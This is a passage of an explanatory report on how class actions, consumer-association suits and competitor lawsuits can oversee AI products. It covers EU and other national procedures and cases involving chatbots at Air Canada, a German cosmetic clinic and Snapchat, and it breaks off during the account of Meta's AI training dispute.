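# Class Actions, Consumer Associations and Competitor Lawsuits as Oversight of AI

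## What is collective litigation, and how could it oversee AI?

Collective litigation means lawsuits that serve a group of people, or the public, rather than one claimant. A consumer association may sue on behalf of consumers, a few injured people may sue for everyone in their position, or a business may sue a rival that gains an advantage by breaking the law. The American class action took its modern form in 1966, and claimants now bring collective lawsuits against companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI).

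Most writing on AI oversight concerns regulators, the public authorities that investigate companies, fine them and issue rules. Courts, by contrast, act only when somebody brings a case, and their orders generally bind only the parties to it. But an order can force a company to change a product, and the risk of a similar order can lead other companies to check theirs.

### Why people seldom sue alone

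Suppose an online retailer, the deploying company, puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. Another company, the developer, built the chatbot. For a year, the chatbot tells customers that they cannot return goods after opening the parcel, although they have a legal right to do so. A million customers believe it, and each gives up a €25 refund.

If a lawsuit costs €2,000 in fees and lawyers' time, it makes no sense for any one customer to sue to recover €25. Lawyers call the decision to let such a loss go "rational apathy". Klerman's *Posner and Class Actions* quotes the American judge Richard Posner as saying that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". The figure came from a dispute over loans against tax refunds. According to Feldman's *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc*, 17 million borrowers were each seeking $15 to $30, so their claims together came to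 at least $255 million.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), known as the Representative Actions Directive, lists obstacles to suing besides money. People may be unsure of their rights or of the available procedures, and they may be psychologically reluctant to go to court.

A further obstacle with AI is that the injured person often does not know an algorithm was involved. The Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports a survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Asked whether their doctors or other providers had ever used AI in their care, 46% were not sure, 37% said no and 16% said yes. The survey covers only healthcare, and it records beliefs, so some of the yes and no answers may be wrong. A patient who does not know that software assessed their case is unlikely to contest that assessment.

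People occasionally sue alone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger without a lawyer won C$650.88 in damages because the airline's chatbot had wrongly said that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The passenger had a screenshot, a loss large enough to be worth pursuing and a tribunal that charged C$125. Even so, the decision came fifteen months after the flights.

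Pooling the claims reduces the cost of suing for each customer. If one case on behalf of all the retailer's customers costs €2 million, that is €2 each, compared with a loss of €25. *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), a Congressional Research Service primer for the US Congress, describes how small claims add up to a sum large enough for lawyers to take the case in return for a share. A class can also include people who do not yet know they have a claim, so it may be enough for one customer to find out.

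AI systems look well suited to collective litigation. *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026), a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons for companies that may face these claims, points out that one model serves so many people that a single flaw can affect huge groups, and that the system's own logs may prove the flaw. But logs help only claimants who can get them. A chatbot may also word its answer differently for each customer, which lets the retailer argue that the customers' claims are too different to be treated as one case.

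### Three forms of suit

In a representative action, an organisation such as a consumer association sues in the interest of people who are not themselves parties. EU law uses the term "qualified entity" for an organisation or public body that a member state has approved to bring such actions. In the example, an association would sue the retailer and ask the court to forbid the false statement and perhaps order refunds. Under the EU directive, the customers cannot interfere with the association's procedural decisions, and in return they pay none of the costs of a refund case except in unusual circumstances.

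Injured people bring a class action themselves. Three customers who kept screenshots would sue the retailer on behalf of everyone in a similar position, mostly for money. Before the case can proceed for the whole group, the court must decide that the group's claims are similar enough to be tried together, a step called class certification. The customers might also sue the developer, arguing that it sold a defective product or failed to warn the retailer of known errors. That claim is harder to make because they bought nothing from the developer. If injuries vary too much for a class action, one judge may instead manage many separate lawsuits together, which are called coordinated individual suits.

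In a competitor suit, a business sues over harm to itself, rather than to recover the customers' €25. A rival retailer that pays every refund the law requires bears a cost that the first retailer has avoided, and it may lose sales if the first retailer uses the savings to lower its prices. The rival would ask for an order to stop the false statements and, where the law permits, for its lost profits. A developer can be the defendant here too. If it falsely advertises the chatbot as 98% accurate on consumer law, another chatbot maker that lost contracts to it may sue.

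The choice of defendant affects how much oversight a lawsuit provides. The deploying company is easier to sue than the developer, because it dealt with the customers and published the chatbot's answers. In the Air Canada decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the idea that the airline was not liable for what its chatbot said. But if a developer has supplied the same chatbot to forty retailers, a judgment against one retailer does not stop the other thirty-nine from using it.

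### Remedies, membership and evidence

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, while damages are money for a loss. The two require different proof. To get an injunction under the European Union directive, a qualified entity need not show that any consumer lost anything, or that the trader acted deliberately or carelessly. This makes AI cases much easier, because the association needs only the false answer and the refund rule, and doesn't have to explain why the model produced that answer. A claim for damages also raises the questions of which customers saw the statement, whether they relied on it, and what each of them lost.

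The remedies also have different effects. An injunction alone would correct the chatbot but let the retailer keep the €25 million, while damages alone would recover the money but might leave the chatbot unchanged. Repayment does not necessarily deter violations, because the directive provides for no punitive damages. A retailer that repays every cent ends up roughly where it would have been if it had obeyed the law, apart from legal costs and some embarrassment.

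How much a collective claim is worth depends partly on who counts as a member of the group. The European Commission's plain-language guide, *Representative Actions Directive*, distinguishes opt-in groups, which include only people who sign up, from opt-out groups, which include everyone affected except those who leave. If 3% of the retailer's customers opted in, the claim would be worth €750,000, which is less than the assumed cost of bringing it. On an opt-out basis it would be worth the full €25 million. Transformative Private Law, a website on private law, observes that voluntary membership also invites free-riding, because people may leave the effort to others. American class actions for damages are opt-out, and EU member states may choose either model or combine them. Nobody needs to sign up when the claim is for an injunction. The drawback of opt-out is that the outcome binds people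 who may never have heard of the case and who can then no longer sue by themselves.

Disclosure, called discovery in the United States, is the legal process that forces a party to hand over evidence. Anyone can ask the chatbot a question, but the retailer holds the records of past conversations and any internal warnings, and the developer may hold the test results. Under the European Union directive, an association must first present the evidence it can reasonably obtain. The court can then order the trader or a third party to disclose more, subject to confidentiality and proportionality. A claimant therefore needs some outside evidence before it can see internal records. One way to get it is a black-box test, in which the tester feeds inputs to an AI system and studies the outputs without access to its code, data or logs.

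Most American class actions end in a settlement, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a settlement binds the class only if the court approves it. This check is needed because someone with €25 at stake will not spend much time supervising the lawyers, who may accept a deal that gives them generous fees and the class little. Klerman describes a worse problem, the "reverse auction", in which the defendant plays competing class lawyers off against each other and settles cheaply. Even a large settlement can leave each person with little. In the United Kingdom's Mastercard case, one of the examples in SCL's *Collective Actions and the uses of AI*, the settlement set aside £100 million for up to 46 million consumers, or a little over £2 each if all of them claimed.

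Defendants have the opposite complaint, that a class can make the possible loss so large that a company settles a weak case. People disagree about how often this happens. Posner rejected a class of haemophiliacs who had contracted HIV from blood products, partly because the manufacturers had won twelve of the thirteen individual cases that had gone to judgment. Klerman recounts that critics replied that companies settle the cases they expect to lose, so their record in the remaining cases is a poor guide to the merits. The same dispute applies to AI companies, so a decision to settle is weak evidence about whether a company's system did what the claimants alleged.

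### Private and public enforcement

All three forms of suit are private enforcement, meaning that private parties go to court to enforce the law, although in Europe a public body can also sue as a qualified entity. Regulators, prosecutors and attorneys general carry out public enforcement. Economists have long debated which harms each controls better, but in practice both often address the same conduct. The International Bar Association's *Collective redress in competition law* calls private suits an indispensable complement to public enforcement because fines go to the public treasury and victims receive nothing from them directly. A regulator could fine the retailer €10 million without any customer getting a refund. A regulator's findings can also be the basis for a later collective suit.

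The think tank ECIPE (2025), however, argues that private enforcement gives businesses more flexibility but leaves them unsure what standard to meet, because courts decide it case by case, and that this uncertainty may hinder innovation. The objection has some force for AI, because the retailer can look up the refund rule but not how much testing a judge will later expect of a company that lets a chatbot explain the rule.

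### The chain from harm to changed system

For a collective suit to work as oversight, six things have to happen. The sections that follow test each link against real cases.

1. Someone notices the harm. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* mentions tenants who sued screening companies after discovering that software had confused them with people who had similar names and criminal records. An applicant who never learns the reason for a rejection has little to bring to a lawyer.

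2. Someone has standing, the legal right to bring that particular case. In US federal courts every class member who is to receive damages must have suffered a concrete injury. A customer who read the chatbot's false answer but never wanted a refund may not qualify.

3. The claimant obtains evidence. A few screenshots prove what the chatbot told a few people. They do not show how many others got the same answer, or whether the retailer knew.

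4. A court decides, or the parties settle. If this takes years, the retailer may by then be running a different model.

5. The system changes. In the Air Canada case the Civil Resolution Tribunal had the power to order a party to do or stop doing something, but its order dealt only with money. The airline had told the passenger a year earlier that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Nothing in the decision obliged it to do so. An injunction is stronger, since a company that disobeys one can face fines, though somebody still has to check the new version.

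6. Others learn of it. Under the European Union directive the losing trader must normally inform the affected consumers at its own expense, and claimants in any member state can use a final decision as evidence when they seek redress from the same trader for the same practice. Other companies with the same chatbot learn something useful only if the decision is public and explains what went wrong.

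Few recorded AI harms seem to lead to legal action. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to code 1,060 incidents from a public repository of AI controversies, and checked its coding against human judgments. Legal action had begun in 176 incidents (16.6%). Compensation was recorded in 6%, design changes in 11% and the withdrawal of a product or feature in 4%. Regulators and government bodies led most of the investigations.

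These percentages are not successive stages of the same cases. A company may redesign a system without any lawsuit, and the counts do not show what prompted each change. The repository relies mainly on public sources such as news reports, so it can miss quiet repairs, and many of the lawsuits were still unresolved. Xiao and colleagues also conclude that cases begun by regulators are far more likely to have concrete consequences than private ones. Part of that gap arises because their category of "repercussions" consists largely of fines, bans and prosecutions, which private claimants cannot impose. Private claimants do seek compensation, but it was recorded in only 65 incidents, and in some of those the company paid voluntarily.

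## Who may sue over an AI system on behalf of others?

Courts normally let people sue only over harm to themselves. A legislature that relaxes this rule has to decide whom to trust with other people's claims. US federal law lets one injured person sue for the rest if a judge finds that person suitable. The European Union (EU) mostly leaves such lawsuits to government-approved organisations. An approved consumer association can sue over a chatbot without first finding a victim. But it can sue only for consumers, and many of the people AI systems assess are employees, students or benefit claimants.

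### How the EU directive works

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires each member state to provide at least one procedure in which qualified entities can seek both injunctions and redress (such as compensation, repair or a refund). National law sets the remaining rules, including how similar the consumers' claims must be.

An organisation first asks its own government for approval. To sue in other member states, it must meet EU-wide conditions. It must have worked publicly for consumers for at least twelve months, be solvent and non-profit, be independent of businesses with a financial interest in the lawsuit, and publish its sources of funding. The government must approve any applicant that meets these conditions and check at least every five years that it still does. The European Commission publishes a list of the approved organisations. Courts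 in other member states must accept this list as proof of standing, but they may examine whether an organisation's purpose fits the case. For lawsuits at home, governments may set their own conditions and may approve an organisation for a single case.

An action counts as "cross-border" only if the organisation sues outside the state that approved it. If the retailer with the faulty chatbot has its headquarters in Ireland, a German association that sues it in a German court is bringing a domestic action, even if some of the customers live in Austria. As long as the ordinary rules on jurisdiction allow the case in Germany, the association can stay in courts it knows, which makes suing easier. Associations from several countries can also join in one action.

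The association must then allege that a trader breached one of the EU laws listed in the directive's Annex I. The breach must harm, or be capable of harming, consumers. The directive defines a consumer as an individual acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession.

An association can seek an injunction without proving loss. Some member states require it to consult the trader first, but it can sue if the trader has not stopped within two weeks. A court can make a provisional order while the case continues. It can also rule on a practice that has already ended, which is useful with software that companies change every few weeks. If a retailer corrects its chatbot's false statement before the hearing, the court may still order the retailer not to repeat it, or declare that the statement was unlawful. The time limit for customers' own refund claims stops running while the injunction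 case is pending.

To get redress, the association must describe the group of affected consumers, though it need not name them all. It doesn't need an earlier ruling that the trader broke the law. A member state can choose between opt-in and opt-out only for its own residents, and consumers who live elsewhere must opt in. A Dutch court could therefore include every Dutch customer of the retailer automatically, while French customers would have to sign up. No single opt-out action under the directive can recover money for every customer of an AI product sold in all 27 member states.

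### Which AI Act duties can associations sue on?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It also sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act has no collective procedure of its own, but one provision adds it to the list in the directive's Annex I, as the European Commission's *Article 110* page shows. A qualified entity can therefore sue over a breach of the AI Act much as it would over a misleading advertisement.

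Article 110 took effect with the bulk of the Act on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI had postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. It left the general starting date alone, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and with it the date of Article 110. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

- **Available since 2 August 2026:** Associations can invoke the original list of banned practices, which includes some kinds of harmful manipulation, and the duties on general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Omnibus suspended neither of these, and that most transparency duties also began on that date. A company must, for example, normally tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.
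- **Available since 2 December 2026:** The Omnibus added bans on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material. According to the Slovenian regulator's guide, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, providers of older systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also meet the Act's rules on marking synthetic content from that date.
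- **From 2 December 2027:** The main duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields. The National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
- **From 2 August 2028:** The same duties begin for high-risk AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

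So an association cannot yet sue a bank because its credit-scoring model fails the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The association may still be able to sue under another law on the list, such as the EU's privacy law or its rules on unfair commercial practices. The false refund advice in the retailer example was already unlawful, whatever software produced it.

Even when a law is on the list, the directive covers a breach only if the provision breached protects consumers. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine plainly does, but it is less clear that a model developer's duty to keep technical documents ready for the authorities does. Consumers may eventually benefit from that duty, but so does everyone else, and a defendant will argue that the benefit to consumers is incidental.

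### Privacy suits that nobody asked for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, offers an older route that suits many AI cases, because a system that scores or profiles people usually processes data about them. Article 80 lets a person instruct a non-profit body to act for them, and to claim compensation where national law permits. It also allows member states to let such bodies sue without being instructed, but that provision does not mention compensation.

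The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this second option permits in *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20), decided on 28 April 2022. The federation of German consumer organisations had sued over Facebook's App Center as it worked in 2012. Users who started a free game there agreed to hand over personal data and to let the game's operator post on their behalf. No user had asked the federation to sue, and it had not shown that Facebook had violated any particular user's rights. The court held that national law may allow such a suit if the data processing is liable to affect the rights of identifiable people. The association may describe a category of people without naming anyone, and it may base the case on consumer law, for example by arguing that the practice is unfair.

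The ruling lets an association challenge how a recommendation or scoring system uses data without first finding a user who knows about that use. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Meta's final appeal in the case only in March 2025, more than twelve years after the conduct in dispute.

### Does a regulator's authority keep associations out?

The EU's newer digital laws rely heavily on public authorities, and TikTok argued that this should keep a consumer association out of court. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and puts the European Commission in charge of enforcing the additional duties of the largest ones. One of those duties is to offer a feed not based on profiling, the analysis of a user's personal data. According to heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg*, visitors to TikTok's website could find this option only by right-clicking on a video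 or an advertised product and choosing "Manage feed". It was not in the three-dot menu, where most people would look.

The Bavarian consumer association sent TikTok a warning in November 2024 and sued in April 2025. It also objected to the website's procedure for reporting illegal content. TikTok replied that these parts of the DSA regulate the market rather than protect consumers, and that enforcing them was up to the Commission and the Irish media regulator. In December 2025, the Irish regulator told TikTok that it had opened an investigation covering the reporting procedure. TikTok asked the German court to suspend the case because the court and the regulator might reach contradictory decisions.

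In *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026), its judgment of 18 March 2026, the OLG Bamberg gave the association everything it had asked for. The court accepted that public authorities supervise the DSA but found nothing in the act that reserves enforcement to them. The act gives users a right to compensation, which would make little sense if only authorities could enforce it. According to its preamble, users may have an organisation exercise their rights, and both the directive and the German statute on injunctions list the DSA. The court reasoned that the clause giving the Commission exclusive powers divides work between the Commission and national authorities and does not concern civil courts. It also refused to suspend the case.

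TikTok must stop using the two designs on its website for German consumers or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. But the ruling was not final when issued. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because no earlier decision had addressed the question, and heise online expected TikTok to appeal. OLG Bamberg acknowledged that the only recent article to examine the matter in depth, by the legal scholar Steinrötter, had reached different conclusions. Steinrötter doubts that the duty to offer a feed without profiling protects consumers at all, since it applies only to the largest platforms. The judges answered that a law can have several purposes, and that a very large platform's market power may justify extra protection for its users. They left open whether an association could sue over a part of the DSA that does not protect consumers.

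Some scholars argue more broadly that the new EU acts push civil society aside by leaving it to file complaints while authorities decide what to do with them. The Omnibus gives this some support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Commission's AI Office "exclusively competent" to enforce the AI Act against two large categories of system. The first is AI that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as the big chatbot developers do, with some exceptions. The second is AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine. The office can demand access to these systems, inspect premises and impose fines. It may act on a complaint, but the new provisions do not oblige it to. If a national authority asks it to look into a company, it must say within four months whether it will act, but the provisions set no such deadline for an association's complaint.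 The company under investigation also has a right to see the office's file, which the association does not have.

None of this bars an association from going to court. If the Bamberg reasoning is right, "exclusively competent" in the AI Act should also exclude only national authorities. The associations' strongest argument is probably that both the AI Act and the DSA are on the directive's list. But the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation like the one the court relied on in the DSA. A defendant in an AI Act case will surely point this out, and a higher court may give it more weight than the Bamberg judges would. For now, it is too strong to say that the new laws have shut associations out, though they give associations little part in the authorities' work.

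### People whom the EU rules leave out

Even a consumer association with secure standing can represent only some of the people an AI system may harm. The legal scholar Nikiforov, writing for Transformative Private Law, argues that EU law contradicts itself here. The AI Act repeatedly refers to risks for "persons or groups of persons", including in its rules on banned practices and impact assessments. But the directive provides a route to compensation only for consumers, and the GDPR only for "data subjects", the identifiable people whose personal data a company processes.

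According to Nikiforov, this leaves out two sorts of people. Some are identifiable but are not consumers, such as workers scored by an employer's software, students ranked by an admissions system, or welfare recipients flagged by an algorithm as possible fraudsters. Others belong to what Nikiforov calls inferred groups, which a model creates by sorting people. A shopping app might send more offers to users whom its model classifies as prone to compulsive spending. These users don't know that they belong to a group, and they may drop out of it next week when the model updates its predictions, so they probably could not find one another or sign up for a lawsuit.

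Excluding non-consumers is the more serious problem. The AI Act's high-risk fields include employment, education, migration and law enforcement, and in most of them the person affected is not buying anything. Credit assessment is an exception, because a private loan applicant is a consumer. When the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, consumer associations will therefore be able to sue on only part of them, and they will be weakest where a wrong decision can deprive someone of a job or a residence permit.

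There are ways around this, but they are patchy. A student who pays a private college may count as a consumer. The GDPR protects workers as well as consumers, so workers can instruct a non-profit body to act for them. The European Union also left member states free to extend the directive's procedure to other areas of law, so a government can pass a law allowing trade unions to bring representative actions over hiring software.

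Inferred groups are a smaller obstacle than Nikiforov suggests, at least when the association wants an injunction. It can ask a court to forbid the shopping app's targeting without identifying anyone the app targets, and the order would protect all of them. Compensation is harder to obtain, but here too the directive requires only a description of the group. "Everyone to whom the app assigned this label between January and June" would be a usable description, and the company's records may show who they were. The association's main difficulty is learning that the label exists and obtaining those records, which is more a problem of evidence than of standing. Nikiforov's objection still applies fully where the company kept no records, or where the system acted on people whom nobody can now identify.

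Nikiforov also argues that nobody may claim compensation for others under the GDPR without their mandate, because the paragraph of Article 80 that allows suits without a mandate does not mention compensation. A Dutch case that Nikiforov discusses makes this look less certain. The Privacy Collective (TPC), a foundation, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of the roughly ten million Dutch internet users whose data they had processed. It alleges that the companies tracked users with cookies, built profiles of them and made the profiles available in automated auctions for advertising space, all without valid consent. TPC seeks damages for the loss of privacy, although almost none of these users have given it a mandate.

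The Amsterdam Court of Appeal nevertheless let the case proceed in 2024. Dutch law requires a foundation to show that it has real support, and the court accepted "likes" on a campaign page together with the backing of civil-society organisations. The court decided only whether the foundation could bring the case, not whether either company broke the law. The *Meta Platforms Ireland* ruling cannot settle the disagreement over mandates, because the German federation sought only an injunction. The Dutch case also does not test whether inferred groups can get compensation, because Dutch internet users were a group before any advertising system sorted them, and most of them could guess that they belong to it.

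Nikiforov wants member states to prefer opt-out procedures and to accept online expressions of support, as the Dutch court did. Opt-out would help people who do not know that a system has labelled them. But applying it to consumers who live in another member state would require changing the directive, and opt-out would not help workers whom the directive does not cover.

### What other procedures allow

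The Netherlands has one of the broadest systems in Europe. Since 2020, non-profit foundations and associations that meet governance and representativeness tests have been able to claim damages for a whole group, whether or not its members are consumers. Dutch residents are included unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. The case must have a close enough connection to the Netherlands. Germany is more cautious and requires consumers who want money from an association's suit to enter their names in a public register. They can register until three weeks after the court hearing closes, so they can see how the case is going before they decide. Germany also treats very small businesses as consumers in these redress cases, so a self-employed seller whom an AI system wrongly suspends from an online marketplace might qualify.

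In US federal courts, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one or more members of a class sue on behalf of all of them. They don't need government approval, and they can be tenants, patients or job applicants as well as consumers. Members can leave a class that seeks damages, but generally not one that seeks only an injunction. A judge must still certify the class, and many AI claims may fail at that step.

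US federal courts are stricter about injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company's software had compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals and wrongly marked many people as possible matches. The US Supreme Court held that 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could claim damages for the false alerts because their reports had gone to other businesses. The other 6,332 had no standing because the alerts had stayed in the company's files. A European association could have sought an injunction against the same practice without showing that a report had gone to anyone. US state courts follow their own standing rules, and California's are more open to some nonprofits.

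The United Kingdom allows opt-out class actions only under competition law. The Competition Appeal Tribunal can authorise a representative, who need not belong to the class, to sue for everyone affected in the country. Claimants can use this route against an AI company only if they can present the harm as a competition problem, for example by arguing that the company abused a dominant position to impose unfair terms. Complaints about a biased hiring tool or a chatbot's false advice will rarely qualify, so the people affected must bring narrower representative claims or sue in their own names. Australia allows opt-out class actions on almost any subject if at least seven people have related claims against the same defendant.

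Since 1985, Brazil has let both public bodies and private groups sue on behalf of others. Prosecutors, public defenders, government bodies and associations that have existed for at least a year can bring a "public civil action" to protect consumers, the environment or other collective interests. Unusually, absent members of the group can benefit if the claimant wins and can normally still sue individually if it loses. This arrangement disadvantages defendants, who can face further claims even after winning.

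Prosecutors are central in China, where since 2017 they have been able to bring civil suits in the public interest over harm to many consumers, though in some fields only when no other authorised body does so. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also allows prosecutors, certain consumer organisations and bodies designated by the internet regulator to sue when a company's handling of personal data violates the rights of many people. Prosecutors may have more resources than associations, but their suits are public enforcement in a civil court, so they offer no check on harms that the state prefers to ignore, including those caused by its own AI systems.

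The table lists the main routes. It excludes competitor suits because a business that sues a rival acts on its own behalf.

| Where | Who may sue for others | For what | Opt-in or opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Qualified entities | Injunctions and redress for consumers, over breaches of listed EU laws | Neither for injunctions; for redress, each state chooses, but non-residents opt in |
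| EU privacy law (GDPR) | Non-profit bodies | Breaches of data protection rights; compensation with a mandate | Individual mandate; national law may waive it, though whether it may do so for compensation is disputed |
| Germany | Qualified consumer associations | Injunctions and redress for consumers and very small businesses | Neither for injunctions; opt-in for redress |
| Netherlands | Non-profit foundations and associations that pass governance tests | Orders and damages for almost any group | Opt-out for residents; normally opt-in for others |
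| US federal courts | Injured members of the class | Damages and injunctions on almost any subject | Opt-out for damages; generally no right to leave for injunctions |
| United Kingdom | A representative whom the tribunal authorises | Breaches of competition law | Either, as the tribunal decides; non-residents opt in |
| Australia | A member of a group of at least seven | Almost any related claims | Opt-out |
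| Brazil | Prosecutors, public defenders, government bodies, associations | Orders and damages for consumers and other collective interests | Neither; a loss normally leaves individual claims open |
| China | Prosecutors and designated organisations | Public-interest claims, including consumer and personal-data cases | Neither |

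## What have consumer associations achieved against AI products?

Consumer associations have won court orders against a cosmetic clinic's chatbot and Snapchat's chatbot in Germany, and against emotion-reading advertising screens in the São Paulo metro. They failed to stop Meta from training an AI model on its European users' posts. Consumers received no money from any of these cases.

In each of the three successes, the association could rely on something the company had shown the public. The Meta case, by contrast, depended partly on facts that only Meta knew. The details of the cases only partly support the conclusion that associations win disputes about what users can see but lose those about what happens inside the model.

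### A clinic's chatbot invents qualifications

Aesthetify, a company in the German town of Recklinghausen, offers minor cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are two doctors known publicly as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Neither has completed specialist training, which in Germany is a recognised course of further training ending in an exam. The chatbot on the company's website falsely stated that they had, a claim that appeared nowhere else on the site.

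On 3 April 2025 the chatbot answered three questions about the directors' qualifications. It called the directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in "aesthetic medicine", then in "aesthetic treatments". The last two specialist titles do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

A week later Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The association asked for €260 in costs and a signed promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the statements. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from answers. It admitted the error, which it called a regrettable technical oversight, but refused to sign or pay. The letter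 was therefore enough to get the chatbot corrected within weeks, and the later lawsuit was about who was responsible.

The association relied on the German law against unfair competition, which forbids misleading statements about a trader's qualifications. Both sides agreed that the chatbot's answers were false. Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its own statements, because the chatbot worked autonomously and nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. It also said that an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's web pages and FAQs, which contained nothing false about the directors. The association replied that it could not know whether this was true.

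The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held Aesthetify responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The law covers any conduct that promotes a business, including conduct carried out through software. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice had treated contracts assembled by an online generator as the work of the company behind it, although no human was involved in producing each one. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the generator used text blocks written by people and that the chatbot might not, but they thought this made no difference. Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could limit its answers, as the quick repair showed. Correct source material was no defence, because the court judged the company by what the chatbot told customers. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's case summary, draws the same conclusion.

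The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rules that apply to businesses whose services other people misuse. People choosing a cosmetic doctor want to know about qualifications, so a careful operator would have foreseen the question, realised that the chatbot might invent an answer, and installed the filter before launch. This reasoning comes close to a duty to test a chatbot on the questions customers are most likely to ask.

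Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The court found no evidence that consumers routinely do such checks, and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

The judgment came on 12 May 2026, thirteen months after the false answers. It forbids the three descriptions, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation. The judges left open whether an operator is also responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions, since the questions in this case were neutral. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the issue was new, and CMS listed the judgment as not yet final in June 2026.

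### Three screens in Snapchat

It is harder to observe how a company uses what people tell its chatbot than to spot a false answer, but the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) won a case over such use against Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The vzbv had also brought the App Center case against Facebook. Snapchat includes My AI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT, and accepts users from the age of 13.

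The Landgericht Köln (2026), Cologne's regional court, granted all of vzbv's requests on 17 September 2026. It made three orders, each referring to a screenshot attached to the judgment.

| Screen | What users saw | What the court forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Popup before the first use of My AI | A notice, which users had to confirm, that My AI could use what they told it to personalise their experience, including advertisements | Using personal data from the chatbot for advertising without a legal basis, as the popup described |
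| Advertising preferences | Three options for targeted advertising, all ticked in advance | Obtaining consent to the use of personal data for advertising through pre-ticked boxes |
| "Interests and lifestyle" | Ticks beside politics, alcohol and gambling, with a note that users could remove them to see fewer such advertisements | Preselecting alcohol and gambling in the accounts of minors |

The federation planned the case this way from the start. *Anlage zur Klage gegen Snap Group Limited* (2024), the annex in which it set out its requests, uses almost the same words as the eventual orders. German courts reject a request for an injunction if it does not make clear to the defendant what is forbidden. As the Hamm judges explained in the Aesthetify case, a reference to the specific incident normally solves this problem. Referring to the incident also meant vzbv did not have to draft a general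 rule on how chatbots may use personal data, or persuade a court to adopt one.

Snap argued that vzbv had sued the wrong company, because Snap's American parent collected the data. It also claimed a legitimate interest in using the data, a legal basis that can replace consent under the GDPR. It denied processing any sensitive data. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026), a report by a digital rights group, says that Snap described sensitive details as something users practically forced on it.

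The court based its answer on Article 9 of the GDPR, which forbids processing data about matters such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless the person has explicitly consented or another listed exception applies. In the reasoning Föhlisch quotes in *LG Köln*, the court said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together, Article 9 governs all of it, and a legitimate interest is not enough to justify the processing. My AI invited new users to ask it all kinds of questions, which the judges saw as encouragement to share personal information. Snap advised against sharing sensitive details, but on a subpage that most users would never read. The judges thought teenagers were especially likely to confide in the chatbot.

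This reasoning is based on the design of the service and does not depend on a particular teenager's chat about an illness or an advertisement that followed. As evidence of how the data was used, vzbv could point to the popup in which Snap itself had described the practice.

The dispute over alcohol and gambling shows even more clearly how useful a screenshot can be. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a Snap spokeswoman told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that the company had never allowed such advertisements to reach minors. Checking this statement would have required Snap's records, but the court held that it was irrelevant because Snap may not preselect these topics for minors.

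The case began in June 2024 and took almost 27 months to reach judgment, far longer than the Aesthetify case. Each violation can cost Snap up to €250,000, and it must pay vzbv €242.99 for the warning letter. The judgment was not final in October 2026, and Snap planned to contest it. In the meantime, vzbv can enforce the orders if it provides €20,000 as security in case a higher court reverses them.

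### The attempt to stop Meta's AI training

In the spring of 2025, Verbraucherzentrale NRW tried to stop Meta from training its AI model on personal data before the training began. In March 2024, Meta had told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its main EU privacy regulator, that it wanted to train the model on data from adult European users. It planned to start that June, but postponed the training after the DPC raised concerns and Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter.

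The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, for an opinion, and the board issued it in December 2024. Meta revised its plans and, after further recommendations from the DPC, introduced a right to object and measures to remove identifying details. In April 2025 Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May, using posts, comments, photos and other content that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram.

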